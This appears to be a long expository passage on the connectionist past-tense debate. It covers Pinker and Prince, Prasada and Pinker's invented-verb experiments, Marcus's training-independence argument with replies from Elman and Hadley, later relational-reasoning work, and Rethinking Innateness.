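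This objection applies the most widely, because it affects any network that represents words only by their features and has nothing that works as a variable. How much it matters in practice depends on how well such a network can perform using resemblance alone.

### Explaining children's errors

The model's U-shaped curve depended on a sudden rise in the share of regular verbs. Pinker and Prince looked for a similar change in the psychologist Roger Brown's records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development. Regular verbs made up about half of the verbs each child used at every stage, including the one at which the child began to overregularize. A burst of new vocabulary did not always precede overregularization.

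Each record covered only 713 utterances and so missed many rarer verbs, most of which are regular. The true share of regular verbs may therefore have risen more than the samples show. Plurals provide better evidence because only 4 of the 25 most common countable nouns have irregular plurals, so children never go through a period when irregular plurals dominate. Yet in the recordings, Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at age two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months.

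Pinker and Prince proposed that young children first store "go" and "went" as unrelated words. Children can't learn a pattern from such pairs until they realize that one word is the past tense of the other. The model skips this step because its training data already match each verb with its past tense. This objection defeats Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation of the curve, but a network trained on a realistic vocabulary might still produce the curve in some other way.

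The two sides also disagreed about errors such as "ated". In the model, such forms arise as blends of "ate" and "eated". Pinker and Prince thought the child mistakes "ate" for a stem and adds "-ed". Children also say "wenting" and "Can you broke those", which no mixture of past tense patterns would produce. In an experiment by the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, children heard a verb in the future tense, which contains the correct stem, and had to put it in the past. Errors like "ated" almost disappeared. This evidence counts against any network that produces these errors by blending.

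Pinker and Prince accepted that the model resembled children in how it treated verbs ending in "t" or "d" and in which irregular verbs it regularized most, but they denied that this favoured networks. When groups of irregular verbs were ranked by how often they were regularized, the correlation between the model and children was 0.77 during the first five passes after the new verbs were added, then fell to 0.31 and 0.14. Pinker and Prince got a correlation of 0.71 just by counting how many verbs share each vowel change, and a learner that strengthens rules with each example could use the same information.

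### Adding -ed to "ploamph"

Pinker and Prince had only informal evidence that people can add the regular ending to any verb, however strange it sounds. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested this with 60 invented verbs in six groups of ten. Three groups varied in how closely they resembled irregular verbs, from "spling", which is like "string" and "cling", through "ning" to "nist". The other three varied in how closely they resembled regular verbs, from "plip", which rhymes with 18 common regular verbs, through "smaig", which rhymes with none, to "ploamph", which breaks English rules for combining sounds.

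In the first experiment, 20 English speakers rated how natural each stem and a past tense form of it sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Irregular forms such as "splung" scored lower the less the verb resembled a family of irregular verbs. Regular forms scored well in every group, averaging at least 4.8. Forms like "ploamphed" scored lower than forms like "plipped", but so did their stems. After Prasada and Pinker adjusted for how odd the stem sounded, resemblance to regular verbs had no measurable effect. A second experiment with 22 speakers, who rated all the past tenses before any of the stems, gave the same result.

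In the third experiment, 24 speakers filled gaps in sentences with the right form of each new word and could give more than one answer. For verbs resembling irregular ones, the average number of answers without a plain regular ending fell from 5.9 per ten verbs in the closest group to 4.6 and then 3.7 in the two less similar groups. The number of regular answers hardly changed across the groups from "plip" to "ploamph".

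Prasada and Pinker then trained a copy of the 1986 model on 422 common verbs and tested it on the same invented verbs. They also ran two variations, one trained on only the regular verbs and one in which the model had to repeat the stem unchanged. The table shows the number of correct answers out of ten.

| | Like "plip" | Like "smaig" | Like "ploamph" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, regular past tense | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
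| Model trained on all verbs, regular past tense | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Model trained on regular verbs only, regular past tense | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Model trained to repeat stems | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The model had trouble adding an ending to unfamiliar stems, and gave "freezled" for "frilg" and "sprurice" for "smairf". The strange sounds alone were not the difficulty, because the model could repeat unfamiliar stems. Competition from irregular verbs was not the main cause either, since removing them from training helped very little.

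The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the model had learned 341 regular verbs, far fewer than an adult knows. Prasada and Pinker doubted that more training would help with "ploamph", since no real English verb sounds like it, but they did not test this. Second, an invented verb that resembles no regular verb is bound to sound strange, so the experiments could not completely separate the effect of strangeness from the effect of resemblance. Prasada and Pinker acknowledged that resemblance might have a small effect on regular forms that they had not detected.

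McClelland suggested that the model failed because it had no hidden layer. But Dana Egedi and Richard Sproat had built a network with a hidden layer, and it gave the correct past tense for only 62 percent of new regular verbs. It also produced "wok" for "wink" and "conflafted" for "conflict". Prasada and Pinker thought that a single network has to compromise between treating all verbs alike for the regular ending and treating even "bring" and "spring" differently for the irregular forms.

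### Memory first, then a rule

The words-and-rules theory avoids this compromise by using two mechanisms. To form a past tense, a speaker goes through these steps:

1. The speaker looks the verb up in memory. Memory stores words as well as their sounds, so "ring" and "wring" have separate entries.
2. If memory supplies a past tense, such as "went", the speaker uses it. Finding it blocks the rule, which is why adults do not say "goed".
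3. If memory supplies nothing, the speaker joins -ed to the stem. This is the default, and it requires only that the word be a verb.
4. General sound rules then determine whether the ending sounds like "t", "d" or a separate syllable.

The memory in this theory works much like a connectionist network. Similar verbs have overlapping representations, so a new verb such as "spling" may bring "splung" to mind, which partly blocks the rule. For irregular verbs, Prasada and Pinker thus accepted much of the connectionist account, and they rejected it only for regular ones.

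A child still has to discover the rule. Pinker and Prince sketched a simple procedure for doing so, as a demonstration rather than a serious theory. From "tip" and "tipped", the learner forms a narrow candidate rule that adds "t" after "p". From "walk" and "walked", it forms another that adds "t" after "k". Since both rules make the same change, the learner merges them into a broader rule, which grows stronger with each further example. Irregular patterns, such as the change from "keep" to "kept", become candidates in the same way. While the candidates are competing, the learner makes some of the same errors as the network.

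The regular rule differs from the other patterns because it also covers their exceptions. "Seep" and "peep" do not follow "keep", and "mend" does not follow "bend", but all three take -ed. The learner can conclude that -ed can attach to a stem with any sound and adopt it as the default.

The theory also predicts that irregular forms will survive only if they are common or belong to families that are easy to remember, because people have to memorize them. The ten most common English verbs are all irregular, and many other irregular verbs rhyme with one another. Rare irregular verbs tend to become regular over the centuries. Each irregular form also needs to be familiar in its own right. Pinker and Prince noted that people will say "forgo the pleasure" but avoid "forwent the pleasure". By contrast, the past tense of a rare regular verb such as "prescind" sounds no odder than its stem.

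Compound words provide another test. If irregular plurals are stored as words, while regular plurals are formed by a rule that applies after compounding, speakers should be able to use only the irregular ones inside compounds. A house can be "mice-infested" but not "rats-infested". The psychologist Peter Gordon found that young children make the same distinction, calling a monster that eats mice a "mice-eater" and one that eats rats a "rat-eater".

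A default should also apply whenever memory supplies no form. Prasada and Pinker listed surnames ("the Manns"), "Walkmans" and "low-lifes", which have regular plurals even though "man" and "life" do not. These cases have no sound or meaning in common, so they would be hard for a network to learn as a group. The default also need not be the most common pattern in a language. Very few German nouns take the plural ending -s, but several tests suggest that it is the default. Networks, by contrast, extend a pattern largely because it is common. English is a poor test between the theories because its regular ending is both the default and the most common pattern.

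Finally, two mechanisms should be able to develop or fail separately. In another of Kuczaj's studies, age best predicted how well children knew irregular past tenses. The best predictor for regular ones was the average length of a child's utterances, a measure of grammatical development. Pinker and Prince took this to suggest two kinds of learning, one that depends on hearing many examples and another that depends on grasping a rule.

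In the strict version of the theory, people never store regular forms, so a new verb gets no benefit from resembling regular ones. In a weaker version, people may store some regular forms, and resemblance may help a little, but the rule still works without it. The weaker version is compatible with Albright and Hayes's finding that resemblance affects people's ratings of regular forms. But it is harder to test, because only an outright failure to inflect an unusual verb would clearly contradict it.

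### What they concluded about networks in general

Pinker and Prince ended their paper by rejecting the claim that networks had made rules unnecessary. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether they meant that no network could learn the past tense. They said no in *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988), which appeared in the AIList Digest, an electronic mailing list. "There may be some nets that can learn it", they wrote, and they were concerned with how children actually do. Their conclusion applied only to pattern associators with distributed phonological representations, which are networks that connect the sound features of the stem to those of the past tense.

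Pinker and Prince predicted that other networks of this kind would fail in similar ways, and cited Egedi and Sproat's network as confirmation. That network had three layers, a different learning procedure and a different way of coding sounds, but Pinker and Prince described its successes and failures as "virtually identical" to those of the 1986 model.

Harnad was not satisfied. He answered that two failed attempts proved little, and that a statistical learner ought to find an ending that works for most verbs. He also complained that the original paper faulted networks whether they learned too little or too much. It criticized simple networks for learning too little, but also said that a network able to learn every correlation was no model of a human being. This was a reasonable complaint about the paper, but the reply had by then made a narrower claim that experiments could test.

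To decide what a successful network would show, Pinker and Prince proposed asking why it has the structure it has. If its designers consulted the theory of rules at every step, the network implements the rule, and the rule is still the explanation. Prasada and Pinker applied this test to a 1991 network by Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach, which had built-in connections for copying the stem to the output, and saw these connections as part of the regular rule in another form.

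The test is easy to apply when designers choose the connections themselves, but harder when a network starts with little structure and develops more through training. Pinker and Prince considered such a network the truly radical possibility. In 1988 they saw no reason to predict that it would master the past tense or to be certain that it would fail.

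## Marcus: why the networks of the 1990s could not extend a relation to new items

Pinker and Prince had objected that nothing in the 1986 model stands for "any stem", and Prasada and Pinker had shown that it handled verbs like "ploamph" poorly. Connectionists could answer that a better network would do better. Ten years after Pinker and Prince, Marcus tried to rule out that answer by working out what a family of networks cannot learn, however large they are. The family includes feedforward networks, in which activation passes only from input to output, and Elman's simple recurrent networks. Both learn by back-propagation or a close variant of it.

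His argument is about learning. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that networks without a hidden layer cannot even represent certain functions, whatever their weights. Marcus granted that some network could represent every function he discussed, so a designer could set suitable weights by hand. He denied that training on a realistic set of examples would find them. The core of the argument has four steps:

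1. People extend some relations to arbitrary new items, in language and in reasoning.
2. To do the same, these networks would have to generalize outside their training space.
3. They cannot generalize outside it.
4. They therefore cannot explain how people extend those relations.

Marcus also concluded that the networks that escape the problem do so by manipulating variables, and that the machinery for manipulating variables must be innate. Neither conclusion follows from the four steps alone.

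### Inside and outside the training space

Suppose each input to a network is a list of features, each with the value 1 or 0. The training set contains the inputs the network trains on. The training space contains every input made up only of feature values that occurred in training, so it is usually larger than the training set.

For example, suppose a training set has just two members, 101 and 011. The first two positions have each held both a 1 and a 0, but the third has held only a 1. The input 111 is therefore new but inside the training space, while 110 is outside it. Marcus compared generalizing inside the space to interpolation and generalizing outside it to extrapolation.

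Many tasks never require extrapolation. A noughts-and-crosses board has 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, even counting those that cannot occur in a game, so a player could in principle memorize them all. Some motor skills may also be specific to the movements a person has practised.

Whether an item falls outside the space depends on how the network codes it. Elman's network has a separate unit for each word, so every new word is outside. So is every new person in the network that Geoffrey Hinton built in 1986 to learn family relationships. Hinton trained it on 100 of 104 facts, such as "Penny is the mother of Victoria", and it got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. But the people in those four facts already appeared in many of the training facts. Anyone who hears that Cain's sibling is Abel can infer that Abel's sibling is Cain. Marcus pointed out that Hinton's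 network could not do this for a new pair of siblings, because it learned about each person separately and never learned that the relation runs both ways.

### Relations that give every item its own answer

Marcus concentrated on what he called universally quantified one-to-one mappings. A mapping is universally quantified if it holds for every member of a class, and one-to-one if each input has its own output. Copying, or f(x) = x, is the simplest case. The regular past tense is another example, because only "fax" gives "faxed". Such mappings cover unfamiliar items too, so the child of a Mr Bfltspk has the surname Bfltspk, and a card player who has never seen a Duke knows that two Dukes make a pair. Sorting numbers into odd and even is not one-to-one, because all even numbers get the same answer.

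These relations are a hard test because a network often treats a new item as a member of a familiar category. For example, Elman's network treated "zog" as another word for a human. This works as long as the right answer is one the network has given before, but in a one-to-one mapping, a new item has a new answer.

Examples alone never determine how to generalize. If 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4, 6 gives 6 and 8 gives 8, most people expect 7 to give 7. But the examples fit equally well with a function that leaves even numbers alone and subtracts 1 from odd ones, so that 7 gives 6. Every learner must therefore favor some generalizations over others. Marcus used a version of this puzzle to test whether the networks generalize as people do.

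### A network that learned to copy even numbers

Marcus built a feedforward network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, and trained it to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 of them, it learned the task easily. He then trained it on only the even numbers, which all end in 0, so that a 1 in the last position was outside the training space.

The network failed to copy odd numbers. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. It still failed when Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples.

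In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the book that developed the argument, he used a four-digit version that is easy to try on a friend:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People answer 1111, while the network generally outputs 1110. The network's answer is consistent with every training example, since the last output digit was always 0, but it reflects a different generalization from the one people make. Marcus's evidence about people came from informal questioning, although few readers will doubt the result.

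### Training independence

The failure follows from the formula that back-propagation uses to adjust weights. For the connection from a unit i to an output unit j, the change is

Δwᵢⱼ = η × δⱼ × aᵢ

where η is the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, aᵢ is the activation of the sending unit, and δⱼ is the error signal of the output unit:

δⱼ = (tⱼ − aⱼ) × aⱼ × (1 − aⱼ)

Here tⱼ is the target, the value that the output unit should have had, and aⱼ is the value it actually had.

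The change to a weight is a product that includes the sending unit's activation, so if that activation is 0, the weight does not change. During training on even numbers, the last input unit is always 0, so the weights leading from it keep their initial random values. What the network learns about the other nine input units does not alter these weights. Marcus called this input independence.

The error signal gives a similar result for outputs, because the signal for output unit j depends only on that unit's own target and activation. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, a hidden unit has an activation of 1, and two output units both have activations of 0.6. One should have been 1, so its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096 and its weight from the hidden unit rises by 0.048. The other, which represents the last digit, should have been 0, so its error signal is −0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144 and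 its weight falls by 0.072. Neither calculation uses the other unit's target or activation. The last output unit learns to stay off while its neighbours learn to copy, and nothing they learn can correct it. Marcus called this property output independence, and the two properties together training independence.

Hidden layers complicate the argument, because all the output units help to shape the hidden units they share. Marcus (2003) replies in "Relations between Variables", a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. However useful the hidden units become, each output unit must still learn its own connections from them separately, so the network is in effect a set of separate classifiers.

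The proof covers only an input unit that stays at exactly 0. If a designer codes "off" as −1, the weights from an unchanging unit do change. For such cases Marcus relied on simulations, which seemed to give the same result. The original paper also assumes that each unit can take only a finite number of distinct values, a condition that later turned out to matter.

Marcus suspected that training independence also explained Prasada and Pinker's results, because words as odd as "ploamph" probably had features that were absent from the model's training data. This is doubtful. Their network repeated such words almost perfectly when its only task was to copy the stem, so most of the input features must have appeared in training.

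### Roses, tulips and blickets

To test Elman's type of network, Marcus trained one with 40 hidden units on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". He then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network never did. Depending on its random starting weights, it either predicted "rose" or "tulip" or did not predict any word strongly.

The kind of link in "a rose is a rose" is common in language. In "Dweezil loved himself", a listener has to connect "himself" to Dweezil in particular, even if the name is new. Marcus also trained a network on sequences like "John loves Mary. Who loves Mary? John does", and it could not answer such questions about new people. Elman's success with "boys who Mary chases" does not show the ability to link a word to a particular new item. To choose a plural verb, the network only has to retain the fact that the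 subject was plural, not whether it was boys or cats.

In another simulation, Marcus trained a network on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan". After "John blickets", with an unfamiliar verb, it predicted both Mary and Susan with an activation of about 0.7, far above any other word. A person might also expect either name, but the network treated them alike only because their training had been alike. When Marcus trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, the prediction of Susan grew stronger and the prediction of Mary grew weaker, since Mary's output unit should have been off on every trial. A person who hears that John blickets Susan should be at least as willing as before to accept "John blickets Mary".

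### Whether more experience would help

These networks were trained on far less than people see and hear, but Marcus argued that more examples of the same kind would make no difference. If each word has its own unit, a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth, because training on the other words would leave that word's unit untrained.

An item can be inside a network's training space for one task and outside it for another. People usually know something about an item before they meet it in a new task, so Marcus tested whether such experience would help a network. He first trained the copying network on all 1,024 numbers, so that every unit had been used, and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It did not extend reversal to the odd ones. Similarly, training Elman's network on "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help it finish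 "a blicket is a".

People manage such transfers easily. Someone who is told that W X H becomes H X W and that H K X becomes X K H knows what to do with S O C, and can do the same with squiggles that are not letters. The comparison with the network is fair in that the letters are familiar and only their use in this task is new. It is less fair in that an adult has reversed many other things before, whereas the network had practised copying, a different operation.

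### Ways out, and what they cost

Critics who read drafts of the paper suggested several solutions to the problem. Marcus argued that each one either fails, or else works because it reintroduces variables.

The most obvious solution is to use distributed codes, so that a new word is a new combination of old features. Marcus objected that some new items will have new features anyway. For example, a network trained with at most five weights on a balance beam, and with a unit for each number of weights, has no trained unit for six. He also objected that distributed outputs can become ambiguous when a network has to give several answers at once, a problem researchers call the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a version of the family network codes Arthur with units 1 and 2, Victoria with 3 and 4, Penny with 1 and 3, and Mike with 2 and 4. To answer that Penny's children are Arthur and Victoria,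 it must turn on all four units, but the same four units also mean Penny and Mike.

The ambiguity is a problem for Elman's network, which is supposed to show every word that could come next. Elman reported that an early version with random distributed codes still made many mistakes after five passes through 10,000 sentences. But "a blicket is a" has only one sensible ending, so here a distributed output need not be ambiguous. For cases like this, Marcus had another argument, that if a network succeeds only because its designer chose exactly the right features, the success is due to the code, and where the code came from still has to be explained.

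A designer could instead use a single input unit whose activation can be any number, and connect it to a single output unit with a weight of 1. This network copies every number perfectly, including numbers it has not received before. Marcus objected that the input unit is a variable, its activation is the variable's current value, and the connection is a copy instruction. He later noted that training can change only the one weight, so the network can learn f(x) = 2x or f(x) = 1.5x but could never learn a list of telephone numbers.

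A "moving window" would let a small network copy strings of any length by giving it one digit at a time. However, most of the computation happens in the part that moves the window and reassembles the output, which carries out the same steps as a program that copies each digit until none are left. Marcus therefore regarded the network as an implementation of a symbolic procedure. He said the same of networks designed with explicit ways to attach values to variables. Nor did he count the words-and-rules theory as an alternative to symbolic rules, since its associative memory supplements a rule and does not replace it.

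The remaining option is to change the learning procedure. An algorithm that adjusted groups of units together would avoid training independence. But Marcus pointed out that it would no longer change each connection using only local information, which McClelland and Rumelhart had presented as distinctive of their models. He added that the result "might well be" a system that manipulates variables.

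His charge is convincing against the single unit and the moving window, where the designer has clearly supplied the copying operation. It is only a suspicion when applied to new learning procedures, because a procedure can be less local without containing any variables. Smolensky and three colleagues were working on such procedures in 1999. Marcus thought this work deserved further study and left open whether it would produce an alternative to variables or another way of implementing them.

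Marcus also conceded, though the 1998 paper had not stressed it, that a network with many units per variable implements a rule if its weights happen to connect each input unit to its counterpart in the output, as in a computer's copy circuit. He therefore rejected both the claim that such networks cannot represent rules and the claim that they always contain hidden ones. He objected that back-propagation finds weights that implement the rule only when training has covered every unit.

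### Elman's reply

Elman answered within months, at a 1998 conference session whose abstracts appeared in *Symposium on Cognitive Architecture* (Elman, Hadley and Marcus). His full reply, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, began by distinguishing two meanings of "outside the training space". An input might contain a feature the network has never been exposed to, or it might contain a familiar word in an unfamiliar position.

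Elman agreed that networks fail with new features and thought that they should. People cannot see infrared light, although pit vipers can detect it. Kittens that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. Infants do better than networks in experiments partly because the "new" stimuli are made of features they have met many times outside the laboratory. Using a separate unit for each word makes the problem worse, because every new word is then a new feature. Elman called such codes unrealistic and said that modellers used them for convenience and to make learning deliberately hard by removing any resemblance between words.

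The comparison is a good objection to the simplest version of the blicket test. Someone who hears "a blicket is a" can hear the word "blicket", which suggests that an untrained unit is a poor model of how people perceive a new word. The comparison is a weaker objection to the pre-training experiments. After many sentences about bees sniffing blickets, the network's "blicket" unit was no longer untrained, yet the network still could not use it to complete the pattern. The comparison does not fit this failure well, because a kitten that has learned to see horizontal stripes in one task can still see them in the next.

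Elman thought familiar words in unfamiliar positions were the more interesting problem, because children hear most words in only a few of their possible positions. He made up a small language with 1,030 possible sentences and drew a sample of 1,000 in which "boy" was sometimes a subject but never an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network predicted other human nouns after "the girl talks to", but hardly ever "boy". After 10,000 trials it predicted "boy" as well. In other sentences "boy" behaved like "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network's hidden states for these words had become similar, and what it learned about the others carried over to "boy".

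With much more training, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Elman saw this as sensible, because if a common word never appears in a position across thousands of sentences, the gap is probably not an accident. English has such gaps, since one can say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice".

Marcus had presented this same behaviour as a defect in the "John blickets Susan" simulation. In both cases the network first extends a pattern and then stops extending it because the predicted word never appears. Whether this is a defect depends on whether people do the same. People could plausibly learn this way that "disappear" takes no object, but nobody concludes, just because the speaker never mentioned Mary, that John can only blicket Susan. Back-propagation treats the two cases alike, and a better model would have to distinguish them.

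Marcus replied that Elman had "obscured the issues". Predicting "boy" as an object is not one-to-one, since several words can follow "the girl talks to", and it is not outside the training space, since the network had been trained on "boy". This is correct, and Elman's simulation does not affect the formal argument. But the simulation weakens some of the evidence that people generalize in ways networks cannot. Marcus had cited an experiment in which children under 23 months heard a made-up noun only as a subject and later used it as an object, which is very similar to what Elman's network did.

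### Hadley's assessment

Robert Hadley, a computer scientist who organized the symposium, agreed with Marcus that people do not finish "a blicket is a" by training an eliminative network in their heads. But in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns* (2001), he rejected Marcus's reasons.

The word "blicket" contains only sounds and letters that every English speaker knows. A realistic code for it would therefore have no new features, and a network with such a code can give the right answer as long as each feature has occurred in training. Marcus could object that this is not true generalization outside the training space. Hadley replied that, in that case, people are not generalizing outside their training space either, so the example no longer supports Marcus's argument. For the example to support it, Marcus would have to show that people give every word a separate code. Hadley also thought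 the superposition catastrophe was much less serious for codes based on meaning, because nouns and verbs share few features of meaning.

People pick up the pattern within seconds, and Hadley argued that connections between neurons change too slowly to explain this. People also can't be relying on practice with the phrase "an X is an X", because they do equally well with a pattern nobody has heard before. In Hadley's example, each line starts and ends with the same noun, with the made-up words "biffle" and "zarple" each said twice in between. After hearing one line with "rose" and one with "frog", people can finish a line that starts with "blicket".

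Hadley concluded that people must be combining skills they already have, such as recognizing words and noticing repetition. He therefore challenged eliminativists to produce a single network that could complete such patterns as a side effect of earlier training on other things, rather than asking whether a network could learn the pattern from a few examples. He ruled out networks made of separate modules that pass data to each other, because he thought they were too similar to traditional symbolic programs.

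This is a better test than the original one because it compares an experienced person with an experienced network. The argument from speed is less secure, because it depends on an estimate that useful changes in the connections between neurons take hours or days. It would fail if some of them happen much faster. Excluding modules also makes the challenge unnecessarily hard, since a theory can reject rules of grammar without claiming that the brain is one uniform network.

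### What else Marcus asked for

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus stopped using the terms "eliminative" and "implementational". In the opening chapter, Marcus (2003), in *Cognitive Architecture*, explained that people tend to hear "implementational" as "merely implementational", although finding out how the brain carries out symbol manipulation would be an enormous advance. Few researchers called themselves eliminativists, either. The labels also suggested a choice between accepting all of symbol manipulation and rejecting all of it. Marcus divided it into three hypotheses that could be true or false separately:

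- The mind represents relations between variables, such as "past tense = stem + -ed".
- It has structured representations that can contain other structures, and so can distinguish the book that is on the table from the table that is on the book.
- It represents individuals separately from kinds, such as Felix as opposed to cats in general.

He argued that the usual networks fall short on all three. Training independence is the problem only for the first.

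According to Marcus, a system that handles relations between variables must keep variables distinct from the items that fill them, represent those relations, attach a particular item to a variable, apply an operation to any item, and discover such relations from examples. Several existing proposals met some of these requirements. In one, a unit for "Sam" and a unit for "seller" fire in the same rhythm to show that Sam is the seller, while "book" and "thing sold" share a different rhythm. Marcus doubted that this could work for long-term memory, because by the usual estimates the brain can keep fewer than ten rhythms apart, and people remember perhaps millions of facts about who did what to whom.

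Marcus preferred registers, small stores whose contents can change at once and then stay fixed. Everyday memory seems to need such stores. For example, a driver who has used the same car park for years can use a different one today and remember that after a single occasion. Marcus suggested that neurons that feed back into themselves could serve as registers, but he had no direct evidence that they do.

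The limits of a class of networks can be decisive evidence against that class, but Marcus wrote that he had "not proven" that the mind manipulates symbols. He thought symbol manipulation was the best explanation available and that someone might invent a better one. He expected ordinary networks to remain useful as models of some kinds of memory, including memory for irregular verbs.

### From failing networks to innate symbols

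Near its end, the 1998 paper makes the bolder claim that only a system with innate machinery for manipulating symbols can extend these relations to new items. By such machinery Marcus meant the general ability to store values in variables and operate on them, which a child would need before learning any particular rule of English. He reasoned that back-propagation detects correlations between features and can never progress from these to correlations between variables. He admitted that some other algorithm might, but saw no evidence that anyone could build one without assuming variables from the start.

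This step is much weaker than the ones before it. The mathematics shows that certain networks, with certain codes and learning procedures, lack something they need, but it does not show what is missing. Every learner needs some inductive bias, as Marcus's own example of the even numbers makes clear, but that bias can be far more modest than a set of registers and a copy instruction. No alternative was known in 1998, which was a reason to look for one.

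Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, found a way for networks to extend a relation to new items in a task closely related to Marcus's. They agreed with Marcus that networks cannot extend sameness to new items if each item, or each yes-or-no property, has its own input unit, and they traced the failure to the same untrained weights. But they attributed the problem to how the items were represented. They represented each item as a list of random numbers instead, so that every unit is active for every item and no weights go untrained.

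They then trained an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer to judge whether two items were the same, and tested it only on items that had never appeared in training. It did better than chance almost at once and became nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. To show that suitable weights exist, Geiger and colleagues also worked out a solution by hand. For items with two numbers each, the hidden units in effect calculate

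|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

This is 0 when the items are identical and greater than 0 when they differ. For (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.8) it is 0.2. The calculation works for any pair of numbers, familiar or not.

Marcus could fairly reply that judging sameness is not a one-to-one mapping, since the only answers are "same" and "different". But Geiger and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on sequences in which the third item repeats the first. This network has to produce the new item itself, and it learned to do so from correct examples alone. It predicted a list of numbers, and the experimenters counted the closest item in the vocabulary as its answer.

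The objection that the code, rather than learning, explains the network's success is weaker here. Random numbers contain no information about which items are the same, so the network had to learn the relation from its training. The way of coding items, which spreads each one over all the units, is still built in, but this is far less than building in innate variables. The results do not contradict the proof of training independence, because Marcus had limited it to units with a finite number of distinct values, but they show that the proof covers fewer networks than his conclusion does.

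Later work on transformers also suggests that the design of the network matters. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proved that fully connected networks of the older kind fail on a large family of tasks with unseen symbols, while transformers can learn these tasks from enough data. However, *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that transformers still have trouble with unseen symbols in practice.

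Marcus offered a biological account of how innate symbol machinery could arise. Activating one gene in the wrong place can make a fruit fly grow a complete eye on its antenna, because that gene sets off a cascade of perhaps 2,500 others. He proposed that similar cascades could build registers and the circuits that operate on them, without any learning. If he is right, the machinery could be innate even though no gene contains a plan for it. But Marcus presented the proposal as a preliminary sketch, and it gives no independent reason to think that the machinery exists.

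## Rethinking Innateness and the nativist reply

Marcus's proposal that genes build registers in the brain is one answer to the older question of what children bring to language before they hear any. The fullest connectionist answer is *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), in which Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates, Mark Johnson, Annette Karmiloff-Smith, Domenico Parisi and Kim Plunkett combined network models with research on brain development.

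Elman and his co-authors insisted that they were "not empiricists" and that every network has some structure before it learns anything, although critics often accuse connectionists of treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. They denied only that children are born with knowledge of grammar or of any other complex subject. They also complained that calling a skill innate often passes for an explanation, even when nobody has said how genes and experience produce the skill.

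### Three ways of being innate

The book distinguishes three things that genes might fix in advance: representations, architecture and timing.

Representational innateness means that the knowledge itself is inborn. *Rethinking Innateness* identifies knowledge with the detailed pattern of connections between neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The equivalent in a network is its weights, which a modeller could set before training to build in knowledge. The book takes an example from the linguist Stephen Crain. In "The Ninja Turtle danced while he ate pizza", "he" can refer to the turtle, but in "He danced while the Ninja Turtle ate pizza" it can't. Crain argued that children must know this restriction innately, because nothing they hear tells them which meanings a sentence can't have. Elman and his co-authors thought that anything so specific could be innate only if genes laid down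 the cortical connections that encode it.

Architectural innateness concerns the kind of system that does the learning. It covers the properties of individual neurons, the layers and circuits within a region, and the pathways between regions. For example, the primary visual cortex is unusually dense in cells, and *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998) reports that this density seems to be fixed before any information arrives from the eyes. In Elman's simple recurrent network, the feedback connections are part of the architecture. They help the network handle sequences well but contain no information about nouns or verbs.

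Innate timing covers how often cells divide, when connections grow and die back, and which regions mature first. A network whose memory grows during training is a simple model of it. Elman and his co-authors expected architecture and timing to explain most of the difference between mice and people.

Whether an inborn constraint is specific to language is a separate question, and they thought that conflating the two caused much confusion. Languages might resemble one another even without an inborn grammar. Every language has to express complicated meanings in a single stream of sound, and speakers everywhere have similar memories and ears, so there may be few good ways to do this. Bates and colleagues compared this to a soap bubble, which is round because a sphere encloses the most volume with the least surface, though nothing in the soap specifies a sphere. The comparison shows that a universal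 pattern need not be inborn, but it does not explain any particular universal of grammar. Bates and colleagues admitted that such metaphors had never produced a convincing theory, and hoped that network models would supply one.

### Too few genes, and cortex that changes its job

Bates and colleagues began their case against inborn representations by comparing the number of genes with the number of connections between neurons. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ such connections. They assumed about a million genes, so each gene would have to account for a hundred million connections even if genes did nothing else. Biologists now put the number of human protein-coding genes at about 20,000, which raises the figure to five billion. Bates and colleagues added that people share about 98 percent of their genes with their nearest primate relatives.

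Given these numbers, genes cannot specify every connection separately. They could still specify some, and an inborn grammar might need only a small fraction of the total, as Bates and colleagues acknowledged. The same genes can also build one kind of circuit many times. The argument therefore depends mainly on experiments that test whether cortex has a fixed function.

In the most famous of these, a team led by Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. Cells in that region came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in visual cortex do, and the grown animals could approach objects they could detect only by sight. Other researchers transplanted pieces of cortex from one region to another, and the pieces developed representations suited to the input they received there.

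Evidence from children supports the same conclusion. Infants with left-hemisphere damage that would leave an adult with a permanent language disorder still reach the normal range for language. Those with damage to the left temporal region are slower to produce words and grammar, but the difference is no longer detectable by age seven. Bates and colleagues suggest that this region starts out good at picking up fine perceptual detail, which happens to suit language. The same damage affects how children pick out the details of a visual pattern.

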